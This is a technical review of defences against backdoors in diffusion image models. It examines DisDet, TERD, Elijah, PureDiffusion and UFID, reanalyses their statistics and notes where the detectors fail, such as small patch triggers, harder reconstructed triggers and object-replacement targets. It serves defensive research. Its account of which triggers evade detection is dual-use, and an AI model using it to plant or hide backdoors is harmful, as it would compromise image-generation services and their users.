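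| CIFAR-10 | TrojDiff | 0.183 ± 0.012 | 0.067 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | BadDiffusion | 0.269 ± 0.015 | 0.067 | 100% |
| CelebA | Clean | 0.007 ± 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.1–0.2% |
| CelebA | TrojDiff | 0.165 ± 0.006 | 0.016 | 100% |
| CelebA | BadDiffusion | 0.260 ± 0.007 | 0.016 | 100% |

Without the detector, TrojDiff's attack success rate ranged from 87.3% to 100%, depending on the dataset, the sampler and the target. With the detector, it was zero in every case. The detector accepted between 99.8% and 99.9% of clean inputs.

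The triggers score slightly lower on CelebA than on CIFAR-10, mostly because clean noise also scores lower there. Subtracting the clean mean leaves 0.152 and 0.158 for TrojDiff, and 0.238 and 0.253 for BadDiffusion, so each trigger distorts the noise about equally on both datasets. CelebA's larger arrays make the distortion easier to distinguish from chance. TrojDiff's average score is about 10 standard deviations above the threshold on CIFAR-10 and about 25 on CelebA.

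Both attacks are easy to detect because they change the overall spread of the values. Clean noise has an average squared value of 1. TrojDiff's blended trigger mixes 0.6 parts noise with 0.4 parts picture, which lowers that average to about 0.52 at most, whatever the picture. In a clean CIFAR-10 array, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.026, so 0.52 is 19 standard deviations too low, and a defender could catch this trigger from the average alone, without a histogram. BadDiffusion leaves the noise at full strength, so its trigger pushes the average above 1.

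Sui and colleagues also compared detection with filters that try to remove the trigger from the noise. Against TrojDiff on CIFAR-10, Gaussian smoothing reduced the ASR from 100% to 5%, and a median filter reduced it to 6%. But both filters made clean images much worse, raising FID from 4.59 to 30.86 with smoothing and to 37.15 with the median filter. With DisDet, which leaves the noise it accepts unchanged, FID was 4.63. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, which lowers the variance and makes nearby values correlated, so the model no longer receives the kind of noise it was trained on.

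### The patch trigger

In the preprint, Sui and colleagues left out patch triggers, arguing that a patch is a special case of blending and is easier for a person to notice. In the journal version, they tested TrojDiff's patch on CIFAR-10 and detected 90.4% of the poisoned inputs. They report the remaining ASR as 9.6%, which counts every missed input as a successful attack.

The paper concludes that the method is effective for both kinds of trigger, but the method misses nearly one in ten patched inputs and none of the blended ones. The histogram includes unchanged values from outside the patch, which dilute the change inside it. The amount of dilution depends on the patch's size, but the paper reports neither that size nor the patch's average PDD score.

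If the poisoned scores have a standard deviation of 0.012, their average must be roughly 0.083, or 0.052 above the clean floor, for 90.4% of them to exceed the threshold. A white patch with the same mixture of trigger and noise as TrojDiff's blended trigger would have to cover about half of the image to raise the score that far. A solid white patch without noise would have to cover about 8% of it, or a 9 × 9 pixel square. The exact figures depend on the bins, but the 90.4% detection rate is not evidence that the detector would find a much smaller patch.

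### What a single threshold leaves open

For the fixed triggers, the paper reports detection at one threshold and gives no ROC curve or AUROC. This omission hardly matters for the blended triggers, because the clean and poisoned scores are so far apart that the AUROC must be practically 1. Any threshold between about 0.07 and 0.14 would give nearly the same result on CIFAR-10.

This matters more for the patch, where a TPR of 90.4% at an FPR of 0.2% is compatible with any AUROC from 0.90 to almost 1, and a defender can't work out how many of the missed inputs a lower threshold would catch. Sui and colleagues did try a lower threshold, one standard deviation above the mean, but they report its effect only on clean noise and on triggers they had fitted to the detector. Those triggers still mostly passed, and the share of clean inputs that passed fell to 84%. They say this requires about 20%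 more generation attempts, since a service that discards 16% of its arrays has to draw 1.19 arrays for every image.

False alarms do little harm when the service draws the noise itself, because it can draw again. But the detector is most useful when someone else can influence the noise, and Sui and colleagues suggest two such situations. In one, compromised hardware adds a trigger to every array, so the detector must check the noise after the hardware alters it. Redrawing would not help, because the next array would carry the trigger too. In the other, a company lets users submit their own starting noise to recreate an image they liked. A false alarm would then block a legitimate request, although an array that passed when the service first generated it would pass again with the same anchor and threshold.

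Sui and colleagues base the choice of three standard deviations on the rule that about 99.7% of values in a Gaussian distribution lie within that distance of the mean. That figure counts deviations in both directions, but the detector flags only high scores, so the expected FPR for a Gaussian score is 0.13%.

PDD scores are not Gaussian, however. They cannot fall below zero, and they have a longer tail on the high side. If every bin were well filled, the clean score would follow a scaled chi-squared distribution with 49 degrees of freedom, and 0.45% of clean inputs would score more than three standard deviations above the mean. That is about 4,500 false alarms per million clean inputs, compared with 1,350 under a Gaussian. At one standard deviation, about 84% of clean inputs pass under either distribution, so the reported 84% is not evidence that the Gaussian rule holds at three.

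The paper's results tables give a pass rate of 99.9% in one place and 99.8% in another for the same thresholds. These imply FPRs of 0.1% and 0.2%, which are closer to the Gaussian prediction, but the second means twice as many false alarms as the first. The paper doesn't give the number of clean arrays behind either figure.

A defender can set the threshold directly from simulated clean noise, without the three-sigma rule. Scoring one CIFAR-10 input took 0.0014 seconds, so scoring a million clean noise arrays would take about 23 minutes.

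### Other tests of Gaussian noise

Statisticians have many other ways to test whether a set of numbers is Gaussian, and Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) review several in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*. Some image-generation methods adjust the starting noise to make the picture more attractive or closer to the prompt, but the adjusted noise can drift so far from Gaussian that the pictures deteriorate. Hwang and colleagues wanted a penalty that prevents this. They did not test backdoors, so they report no TPR or FPR, but the quantities they measure can be computed directly on an incoming array.

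Hwang and colleagues list several classical tests, including Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling and Cramér–von Mises. All three sort the values and compare the share below each point with the share expected under a Gaussian. Kolmogorov–Smirnov uses the largest gap, Cramér–von Mises combines the squared gaps over the whole range, and Anderson–Darling does the same with extra weight on the tails. None of them uses bins, so empty bins are not a problem. Hwang and colleagues did not use these tests because their own penalty has to be differentiable, but a defender who only needs a score does not have that constraint.

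A simpler approach is to check a few moments, such as the mean, the variance and the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. If the values are roughly Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², their KL divergence from the standard Gaussian is

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

This formula needs only two estimates, the mean and variance, instead of 50 bin shares, so it has less random variation. But it misses any change that leaves both the same.

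A histogram can detect many kinds of change in the input noise, but only when the change is large. The sum of the values detects the artificial trigger that adds 0.05 to every value with an AUROC of 0.975. By the formula above, that trigger raises the KL divergence by only 0.00125, about a tenth of the standard deviation of clean PDD scores on CIFAR-10, so the AUROC of the PDD score would be about 0.53, hardly better than guessing. TrojDiff's and BadDiffusion's triggers change the noise enough for the histogram to detect them.

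Like the PDD score, all of these tests depend only on the values and not on their order. Shuffling a poisoned array would destroy the trigger's pattern but leave the score unchanged. Hwang and colleagues demonstrated this limitation with FLUX. They started from a checkerboard and adjusted it to satisfy penalties on the mean and variance, the kurtosis or the overall norm. After 10,000 steps, the distribution of values was closer to Gaussian, but the checkerboard was still plainly visible.

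They address this by examining the power spectrum, which measures how much of the array's variation occurs at each spatial frequency. A Fourier transform of n independent standard Gaussian values gives coefficients whose sizes, divided by √n, follow a known distribution with a mean of about 0.89. A regular pattern concentrates its energy in a few frequencies and makes those coefficients too large. For example, a pattern that alternately adds and subtracts 0.2 along a sequence of 3,072 values raises the average square by 0.04, or 1.6 standard deviations, which a defender could easily put down to chance. The same pattern shifts the Fourier coefficient at the frequency of the alternation by 11 standard deviations. The fast Fourier transform is fast enough to run on every input alongside a histogram.

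Hwang and colleagues shuffle the values at random before taking the transform, because true Gaussian noise should pass the test in any order. A backdoor detector should keep the original order, because shuffling would scatter the pattern it is meant to find.

Passing both tests does not prove that an array is clean. Hwang and colleagues warn that a low value of their combined penalty does not guarantee that an array is Gaussian, and they consider finding an efficient, principled measure of this an open problem. The task is hard partly because these tests check for any departure from Gaussian noise rather than a specific one. Mo and colleagues narrow the search by first estimating the trigger from the suspect model, then testing whether the input is more probable as clean noise or as noise containing that trigger.

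## Comparing likelihoods with a reconstructed trigger

A defender who knows the trigger only has to decide whether an array of noise x came from the clean distribution N(0, I) or the poisoned distribution N(r, γ²I), where r is the trigger and γ is the strength of the noise mixed with it. The defender computes the likelihood of x under each distribution and flags x if it is more likely under the poisoned one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of x has a higher TPR at the same FPR.

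### The test with a known trigger

BadDiffusion leaves γ at 1, which keeps the algebra short. For a Gaussian with variance 1, the log-likelihood of x is a constant minus half the squared distance between x and the mean. The log of the likelihood ratio is therefore

½‖x‖² − ½‖x − r‖² = r·x − ½‖r‖².

Here r·x multiplies each value of the input by the matching value of the trigger and adds up the products, and ‖r‖ is the trigger's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The defender flags x when

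r·x > ‖r‖²/2,

which happens when x lies closer to the trigger than to an array of zeros.

Dividing r·x by ‖r‖ gives the same two bell curves as in the earlier Gaussian example, with d = ‖r‖. The threshold is halfway between their means, so both kinds of error are equally common:

FPR = 1 − TPR = Φ(−‖r‖/2).

In that example, the trigger's length was 2.77 and the error rate was 8%. At a length of 6 the rate is 0.13%, and at 10 it is about 3 in 10 million. A white 4 × 4 square that adds 1 to each of its 48 values has a length of 6.9, so the test would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. The 3,024 unchanged values would dilute a histogram score, but they do not affect r·x because the trigger is zero there.

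The average log ratio over poisoned inputs is ‖r‖²/2, which is also the KL divergence of the poisoned distribution from the clean one. If γ is not 1, the divergence for an array of n values is

½[‖r‖² + n(γ² − 1 − ln γ²)].

With TrojDiff's blended trigger on CIFAR-10, γ is 0.6 and the second term contributes 586, while the trigger picture contributes at most 246. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the reduced variance, so the defender can detect this trigger even with a poor copy of the picture.

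### Recovering the trigger from the model

In practice, the defender has to estimate r from the suspect model. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for diffusion models. The known noise attacks train the network to shift its noise estimate by some multiple of the trigger whenever the trigger is present. Averaging the estimate over many noise arrays ε cancels the noise and leaves the shift. Elijah therefore uses gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, to find an array τ such that the network's average output for ε + τ at the noisiest step equals 0.5τ. The defender needs the weights but no images.

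The factor of 0.5 is a guess, and Mo and colleagues object that the right value depends on the attack. They write the shift as d(t)·r, where d is zero for TrojDiff and depends on a function known only to the attacker for VillanDiffusion. The guess is good for BadDiffusion. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, derive the factor √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 + √α_t), where α_t is the ratio of ᾱ_t to its value one step earlier. This factor is about 0.50 at the last step of the usual DDPM schedule. Mo and colleagues have the same formula but give its limit as 1, which makes Elijah's guess look worse than it is.

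TERD, the method of Mo and colleagues, removes d from the problem. It takes two independent noise arrays, ε₁ and ε₂, and combines each with the same candidate trigger r at the same step t. It then subtracts the true noise from the network's estimate in both cases. If r is the real trigger, both remainders equal the same shift, so their difference is zero whatever d is. The loss is

L(r) = ‖[F(x_t(ε₁, r), t) − ε₁] − [F(x_t(ε₂, r), t) − ε₂]‖ − w‖r‖,

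where F is the network's noise estimate and w is a small weight, 0.00005 on CIFAR-10 and ten times that on larger images. Without the last term, an array of zeros would also score well, because a backdoored model estimates the noise accurately on clean inputs too. The last term lowers the loss for longer candidates.

The triangle inequality guarantees that the difference between the two remainders can't exceed the sum of the errors that the attacker minimised in training, so the real trigger must give a small difference. The argument doesn't rule out other arrays that also give a small difference.

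To compute the loss, the defender also needs x_t = a·x_0 + b·ε + c·r, but doesn't know the target image x_0 or the attacker's schedule c. TERD deals with this in two stages:

1. The first estimate uses only the noisiest 1% of steps, where a is close to 0 and c is close to 1. A random Gaussian array stands in for the target, and the defender updates r 3,000 times. Mo and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between noised versions of the real target and of the stand-in never increases with t, so the substitution does least harm at these steps.
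2. The refinement feeds the rough trigger to the model, runs ten DDIM steps and treats the resulting image as the target. The loss now also covers the least noisy 1% of steps, where x_t is almost the target itself. The defender makes another 1,000 updates and regenerates the target image for each one.

The refinement depends on the first stage, since a rough trigger that fails to activate the backdoor produces an image that isn't the target.

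On one A100 graphics processor, the whole reconstruction took 11 minutes for BadDiffusion, 15 for TrojDiff and 24 for VillanDiffusion, less than 1% of the time needed to train each model from scratch. The defender reconstructs the trigger once per model, and checking an input then takes less than 0.003 seconds.

### Results on poisoned noise

Mo and colleagues tested six combinations of trigger and target for each attack on CIFAR-10, drawing 50,000 arrays from each distribution. The reconstruction error in the table is the length of the difference between the estimated trigger and the real one, averaged over the six combinations.

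| Attack | Elijah's reconstruction error | TERD's reconstruction error | Poisoned inputs TERD flagged | Clean inputs TERD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 32.90 | 20.69 | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | 22.60 | 4.26 | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 43.03 | 30.03 | 100% | 100% |

TERD's input test also scored 100% on both classes for models that generate larger face images, for two related kinds of generative model, and at poisoning rates from 2% to 20%.

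With no false alarms in 50,000 clean arrays, the FPR for a given model is below 0.006% with 95% confidence. The 50,000 poisoned arrays are less informative than they seem, because the detector compares every input to a model with the same reconstructed trigger. If the reconstruction is bad, it may miss nearly all the poisoned inputs. The effective sample size is closer to 18, the number of attack settings, and 18 successes out of 18 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%.

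Computing the scores also requires some knowledge of the attack. Mo and colleagues fixed γ at 1 for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion but estimated it together with the trigger for TrojDiff. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to estimate γ every time or run both versions.

The experiment on trigger size is hard to interpret, because TERD scored 100.00% even with 4 × 4 triggers. If such a trigger has pixel values between −1 and 1 and is zero everywhere else, its length is at most 6.9. The test would then misclassify about 13 in every 50,000 BadDiffusion arrays even if it used the exact trigger, and the average over the three attacks would not round to 100.00%. A likely explanation is that the trigger arrays also had non-zero values outside the square. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about triggers that change only a few pixels.

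### Why a rough reconstruction can be enough

A CIFAR-10 trigger with values between −1 and 1 can have an L2 norm of at most 55.4, so TERD's average error on VillanDiffusion is more than half the maximum. This rough copy of the trigger still separates the two distributions perfectly.

Let r̂ be the reconstruction and e = ‖r̂ − r‖ its error. If γ is 1 and the defender uses r̂ in place of r, the error rates become

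FPR = Φ(−‖r̂‖/2)

1 − TPR = Φ(−(‖r‖² − e²) / (2‖r̂‖)).

The test catches more than half of the poisoned inputs exactly when e is smaller than ‖r‖. Suppose e is 20.69, as for BadDiffusion, and the error is at right angles to the trigger. If the trigger's length is 30, the test misses fewer than one poisoned input in a billion. At a length of 25 it misses 0.1%, at 22 it misses 18%, and at 20 it misses 69%. A large error is tolerable because Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of only 1 along any one direction, however many values the array has, so a trigger of length 30 shifts the input by 30 standard deviations.

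Most of the misses at a length of 20 are avoidable. The reconstruction is 28.8 units long, so the equal-likelihood rule puts the threshold 14.4 standard deviations above the clean mean. Poisoned inputs average 13.9 standard deviations above that mean, so most fall just short of the threshold, though hardly any clean input would come near either value. Flagging x when r̂·x > 3.09‖r̂‖ would instead give an FPR of 0.1% and practically no misses. The defender can compute this threshold from r̂ alone, without a reference set. Both rules rank the inputs identically, so they have the same AUROC, which is almost exactly 1.

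The clean error rate depends only on the length of r̂, so it can't show whether the reconstruction is right. A long array unrelated to the real trigger would let through both clean and poisoned noise. A very short one would flag many clean inputs, approaching half of them under the equal-likelihood rule. TERD's reconstructions for clean models tend towards zero, so it makes sense to run the input test only on models that already look backdoored.

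### Which class TERD calls positive

Mo and colleagues define TPR and TNR as the detected proportions of "the benign or backdoor input/model", respectively, and their input-detection algorithm outputs 1 for a clean input. Clean is therefore the positive class, so their TNR is the share of poisoned samples caught, which is the TPR as defined here. The caption to the TERD results in *BackdoorDM* follows the same order.

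The counts support this reading, though not perfectly. The whole-model tests used 100 clean and 120 backdoored models. All six TPR figures for Elijah are whole percentages, as they must be for 100 models. Three of its TNR figures, 51.67%, 47.50% and 58.33%, are impossible with 100 models but match 62, 57 and 70 out of 120. Two other TNR figures fit neither total.

The choice of positive class doesn't matter when both figures are 100%, but it changes how to read the tests in which Mo and colleagues removed a stage of TERD. With only the first estimate, the input test scored 100% on one class and 94.44% on the other. With only the refinement procedure, started from random noise, the second figure was 89.19%. The shortfalls from 100%, 5.56% and 10.81%, would be false-alarm rates under the usual definitions, but under the paper's definitions they are rates of missed attacks, and the detector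 raised no false alarms.

The formulas also predict misses when the reconstruction is long but inaccurate. The 94.44% is 17 out of 18, the result the test would give if it caught everything in 17 settings and nothing in the other. The 89.19% is slightly more than 16 out of 18. Yet the average reconstruction error rose only from 18.33 to 21.90 and 23.56, so it is hard to tell from the average that the method has failed on a particular model.

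How we interpret these rates matters even more for whole models. With the first estimate alone, TERD's published TPR was 33.33% and its TNR was 88.89%. By the paper's definitions, TERD wrongly flagged two thirds of the clean models and caught most of the backdoored ones.

### Testing the whole model

Elijah was designed to test models rather than inputs. It adds the reconstructed trigger to fresh noise, generates a batch of images, and measures how much the images differ from each other and how noisy they are. A backdoored model should produce nearly the same clean-looking target every time. An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models and reported average accuracy close to 100%, with 98% for TrojDiff. Comparing the images should work less well when the backdoor's target is a whole class.

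TERD examines the reconstructed trigger instead. It computes the KL divergence from clean noise separately for each value in the trigger array, then takes the mean and variance of those divergences. A trigger that covers the whole image raises the mean, and a small patch raises the variance. For a defender with only clean models, Mo and colleagues set each threshold at the clean mean plus three standard deviations. They report no errors on 100 clean and 120 backdoored models. They also set the thresholds using 100 clean models, and if these were the same ones, the lack of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate.

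### Tests by other researchers

*BackdoorDM*, a benchmark, reran TERD's input test against BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion and again found 100% accuracy on both classes. It used the Hello Kitty picture as the trigger for TrojDiff and a grey box for the other two. These triggers are familiar, so the rerun confirms the original result without testing it on harder ones.

Truong and Le tested their own reconstruction method, PureDiffusion, on harder triggers, such as warning signs and a larger stop sign. They ran whole-model detection on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. TPR has its usual meaning in their paper, so the table shows the share of backdoored models each method detected.

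| Attack | TERD, standard triggers | TERD, harder triggers | PureDiffusion, harder triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 96.20% | 11.74% | 92.64% |
| TrojDiff | 92.54% | 65.46% | 98.25% |
| VillanDiffusion | 88.85% | 5.75% | 76.20% |

PureDiffusion uses the first 50 denoising steps, whereas Elijah uses only the first step. At each step, PureDiffusion compares the network's output with the shift that the attack's formula predicts, then refines the result with a two-noise loss similar to TERD's. It flags a model if either the reconstructed trigger or the similarity of the generated images looks suspicious. Truong and Le chose the harder triggers and had a competing method to promote, so the size of PureDiffusion's advantage needs independent confirmation.

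TERD's reconstruction can fail. For five of eight difficult trigger–target pairs on DDPM-based models, the reconstructed trigger never activated the backdoor. The errors in those five cases were between 39 and 42, compared with 13 to 14 in the three successful ones. The target also mattered. TERD recovered one warning-sign trigger well when the target was a cat, with an error of 13.01, but failed when the target was a pink hat, with an error of 39.23.

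One of the failures was a small stop sign paired with the hat. Mo and colleagues appear to have included the same pair in their CIFAR-10 tests, where every score was perfect. The poisoning rate might explain some of the difference, since Truong and Le found that TERD struggled to reconstruct this trigger when about 10% of the training data was poisoned, although Mo and colleagues report perfect detection at rates as low as 2%. The two papers also measure different things, and a reconstruction that doesn't activate the backdoor might still resemble the trigger enough to detect poisoned inputs. Under the equal-likelihood rule, a reconstruction with an error of around 40 could do this only if the trigger were unusually long.

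A reconstructed trigger can also activate the backdoor more often while resembling the real trigger less. When Truong and Le used only the loss based on the predicted shift, the reconstructed triggers activated the backdoor 92.75% of the time but had an average error of 29.82. With only the two-noise loss, they activated it 72.89% of the time and the average error was 19.33. Which reconstruction is better may therefore depend on the test. A whole-model test that examines outputs needs a pattern that activates the backdoor, while an input test needs one that resembles what the attacker adds to the noise.

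*BadRSSD* (2026), a paper about a new attack, also evaluates TERD, but the procedure it describes searches for a trigger that leads to a known target. TERD's defender doesn't know the target, so that evaluation can't count as a replication. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) still lists TERD and PureDiffusion among the main defences for diffusion models that take no prompt. Both methods assume that the trigger is an array added to the starting noise, so they can't reconstruct a trigger word, which leaves that noise unchanged.

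## Perturbing the input and measuring how much the output changes

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, look for backdoors by comparing generated images. The defender makes several slightly altered copies of a query, runs them all through the model and measures how similar the resulting images are. Copies of a clean query should give different images. If the query contains a trigger for a fixed target, each copy contains the trigger too, and the model keeps returning the target. High similarity therefore suggests that the query contains a trigger.

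A defender needs only black-box access to perturb the input and measure how much the output changes. The method works for both noise and prompts, but to perturb the noise, the defender must be able to choose the starting array.

Guan and colleagues describe the attack as a confounder, a hidden common cause. The attacker puts the trigger in the input and also chooses which image it produces, and changing the rest of the input does not break the link between trigger and image.

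### From one query to a score

By default, UFID processes a query as follows:

1. It makes four altered copies. For noise, it adds 0.01·ε to the array, with a fresh ε from N(0, I) for each copy. For a prompt, it appends a random phrase from a pool of unrelated ones, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
2. The model generates an image from the original query and from each copy, five in total.
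3. An image encoder, by default a version of CLIP, turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that point in similar directions for images with similar content.
4. UFID computes the cosine similarity S of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.
5. It combines the similarities into one score and flags the query if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

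The score comes from graph theory. If the images are the nodes of a graph and the similarities are weights on its edges, the *graph density* is

DS = Σ S(m, n) / (M(M − 1)), summed over all pairs with m < n,

where M is the number of images. Here is an invented example with four images from a clean query:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | – | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
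| Image 2 | 0.62 | – | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Image 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | 0.59 |
| Image 4 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 | – |

The similarities of the six different pairs add up to 3.60, so their average is 0.60 and the density is 3.60/12 = 0.30. If a triggered query gave six similarities averaging 0.94, its density would be 5.64/12 = 0.47.

The density is half the average because the sum counts each pair once and the divisor counts it twice. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC is unaffected, but it matters for the threshold. To set τ, Guan and colleagues generate one image from each of 20 clean queries, compute each image's average similarity to the other 19, and take the largest of these averages. If the four images in the table came from four clean queries, their averages would be 0.58, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.61, so τ would be 0.63. A density from four images can never exceed 0.5, so the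 detector would flag nothing. With the default of five images and M kept at 4, the maximum is 0.83, so the mismatch is smaller but remains. A reimplementation of UFID can avoid it by using the plain average for both the score and the threshold.

The score is based on comparing images from variants of a single query, but the threshold is set by comparing images from unrelated clean queries. Five variants of a prompt about a dog will probably all produce images of a dog, so those images may be more alike than images from 20 different captions, even without a trigger.

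### What the theorem assumes

Guan and colleagues support the method with a theorem. It treats generated images as draws from Gaussian distributions, with variance σ_c for clean outputs and σ_b for backdoored ones. The first step is a lemma that if added noise multiplies the variance of the input by ρ², the variance of the output is divided by ρ². The theorem then states:

if σ_c ≥ σ_b + ρ², then after the noise is added, σ_c′ − σ_b′ ≥ 1.

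The theorem assumes that clean outputs vary more than backdoored ones before the perturbation. The proof divides both sides of this inequality by ρ² to show that they also vary more afterward. By the lemma, the perturbation makes the gap smaller.

The assumed margin can't hold for images on the usual scale. Pixel values between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1, but the proof sets ρ² to 2, which requires a σ_c of at least 2. The algorithm adds much weaker noise, which makes ρ² about 1.0001, but this is still slightly too large. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same images would have about 16,000 times the variance and could easily satisfy the condition. Because the condition depends on the choice of units, it is of little use for predicting whether a detector will work.

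The lemma is doubtful too. A diffusion model of Gaussian data is simple enough to solve exactly. With mean x_c and variance σ_c, a sampler that takes many small steps and adds no fresh noise turns the starting array x_T into

x_0 ≈ x_c + √σ_c · x_T.

Doubling the variance of the input therefore doubles the variance of the output, whereas under the lemma it would halve. By the same formula, two weakly perturbed copies of one query that differ only in their 0.01·ε give images that differ by about 1% as much as images from unrelated arrays. Real image models are not linear, but with a sampler such as DDIM, a clean query could easily give five nearly identical images and look poisoned.

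The DDPM sampler avoids this problem because it adds fresh noise at every step. A clean array submitted five times unchanged would give five different images, so the perturbation may contribute very little to the differences between outputs. Guan and colleagues tested DDPMs for the noise attacks, so their results support comparing repeated outputs more than they support the claim that a small change to a clean input greatly alters the image.

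In practice, UFID requires a weaker condition than the theorem assumes. Clean outputs must vary more than backdoored ones by a margin the encoder can detect, and whether they do depends on the attack.

### Results by attack

For models that take no prompt, Guan and colleagues scored 1,000 clean noise arrays and matching arrays with the trigger added.

| Attack and target | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: precision, recall | CelebA: AUROC | CelebA: precision, recall |
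|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDiff, one fixed image | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93, 0.92 |
| TrojDiff, a class the model already generates | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90, 0.89 |
| TrojDiff, a new class | 1.00 | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91, 0.92 |
| BadDiffusion, one fixed image | 1.00 | 0.93, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97, 0.95 |

The prompt-trigger experiments used Stable Diffusion and two sets of captioned images, CelebA-D (faces) and Pokemon (cartoon creatures). The RickRolling attack appears twice because it has two versions, one that replaces the whole prompt and one that only adds an attribute. The Personalization attack uses a few mismatched examples to teach the model a false meaning for a word.

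| Attack and target | CelebA-D: AUROC | CelebA-D: precision, recall | Pokemon: AUROC | Pokemon: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, one fixed cat image | 0.96 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91, 0.93 |
| RickRolling, "a drawing of a bird with blue eyes" | 0.90 | 0.87, 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.83, 0.85 |
| RickRolling, black-and-white style | 0.87 | 0.82, 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80, 0.81 |
| Personalization, a cat toy | 0.82 | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.73, 0.77 |

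The averages match the paper's claims of nearly 100% AUROC without prompts and about 90% with them. On both captioned datasets, AUROC falls as the attacker fixes less of the picture. It is highest when the attacker fixes a single image, followed by a description, a style and an object.

Neither headline figure guarantees good detection at a low FPR. An AUROC reported as 1.00 may be as low as 0.995 before rounding, and a detector can reach 0.995 while catching no poisoned samples at FPRs below 0.5%. If clean and poisoned scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.90 would mean a TPR of about 30% at 1% FPR, and an AUROC of 0.82 would mean about 15%. Guan and colleagues don't report TPR at a fixed FPR.

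The encoder affects UFID's results more than Guan and colleagues suggest when they write that UFID works well with different encoders. Against VillanDiffusion on Pokemon, AUROC was 0.97 with one version of CLIP and 0.64 with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs.

### Why precision and recall lag behind AUROC

TERD, from Mo and colleagues, scored 1.00 on every measure in the noise tests. Guan and colleagues report that UFID scored lower than TERD by at most 8% in precision, 7% in recall and 1% in AUROC. These figures match the averages for each dataset if precision and recall are swapped, since UFID's average precision on CelebA was 0.93 and its average recall was 0.92. The largest gaps on a single attack were 10 points in precision, 11 in recall and 4 in AUROC, all for TrojDiff's existing-class target on CelebA.

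The AUROC gap is smaller because AUROC depends only on the ranking, while precision and recall also depend on the threshold. In an extreme case from the tests of other encoders, UFID with a large DINO V2 encoder had an AUROC of 1.00 against TrojDiff's new-class target on CIFAR-10, but a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.67. The ranking was almost perfect, but UFID still misclassified many samples at the chosen threshold.

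Those three numbers are incompatible under the usual definitions. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.67 imply an FPR of about 17%, and no ROC curve through that point can have an area above 0.945. The numbers are compatible if Guan and colleagues computed precision and recall twice, once with poisoned inputs as the positive class and once with clean inputs, and averaged the results. All 18 pairs of precision and recall that they list for TrojDiff's fixed-image and new-class targets on CIFAR-10 with nine encoders also fit this explanation, but the BadDiffusion figures fit it less well.

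Recall averaged in this way is the mean of the TPR and the true-negative rate. When the scores separate clean from poisoned inputs almost perfectly, a badly placed threshold makes nearly all its errors on one class. UFID's recall of 0.67 would then mean that it either flagged 66% of clean inputs or missed 66% of poisoned ones. A defender would want to know which, but the averages are the same in both cases. The recall of 0.94 in the first row of the noise results would mean that 12% of one class was misclassified.

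Guan and colleagues found that the threshold τ rose gradually as they used more clean samples, and that performance dropped slightly when they used very many. They suggest that the extra samples added noisy information. A simpler explanation, which probably accounts for much of this, is that the threshold rule takes a maximum. That maximum tends to rise with the number of samples until the threshold starts to miss poisoned inputs.

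A better rule would be to run clean queries through the whole procedure, including the copies, and choose the threshold from their scores. By the conformal rule described earlier, an FPR of 0.1% requires at least 999 clean queries, or 4,995 generated images. This would take about 35 minutes at the speed Guan and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

### The cost of extra generations

UFID generates five images for every query instead of one. Guan and colleagues timed it on a CIFAR-10 model attacked with TrojDiff. Generation without UFID took 0.82 seconds per sample. The larger batch raised this to 1.56 seconds, and computing the similarities brought it to 2.10 seconds, about 2.6 times the original.

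The larger batch less than doubled the time, presumably because a graphics processor can generate several small images in parallel. In a busy service whose processors are already full, generation time could rise closer to fivefold. Guan and colleagues call the delay slight for 512 × 512 images from Stable Diffusion, which usually needs only about 25 steps, but the number of extra images is the same. DisDet and TERD check an input in milliseconds, without generating any images.

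### Varied targets and repetitive clean prompts

UFID can detect a target that varies within a class if images in that class vary less than the model's normal output. Two generated horses may share few pixels, but CLIP places them closer together than a horse and a lorry. Guan and colleagues also tested UFID with CLIP replaced by SSIM, a measure of local structure that needs no trained network. On CIFAR-10, AUROC against TrojDiff's existing-class target fell from 0.98 to 0.84, but it stayed at 1.00 for the fixed image.

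The contrast disappears if triggered images are as varied as normal ones. BadT2I, an attack that Guan and colleagues tested separately, can make the model draw a bicycle when the prompt asks for a motorbike and contains the trigger. The rest of the scene still follows the prompt, so it changes from copy to copy as usual. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that graph density hardly separates the two groups in this case. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a competing detector, shows the same problem in plots of the embeddings. The perturbed outputs stay close together under a fixed-image attack but scatter under object replacement.

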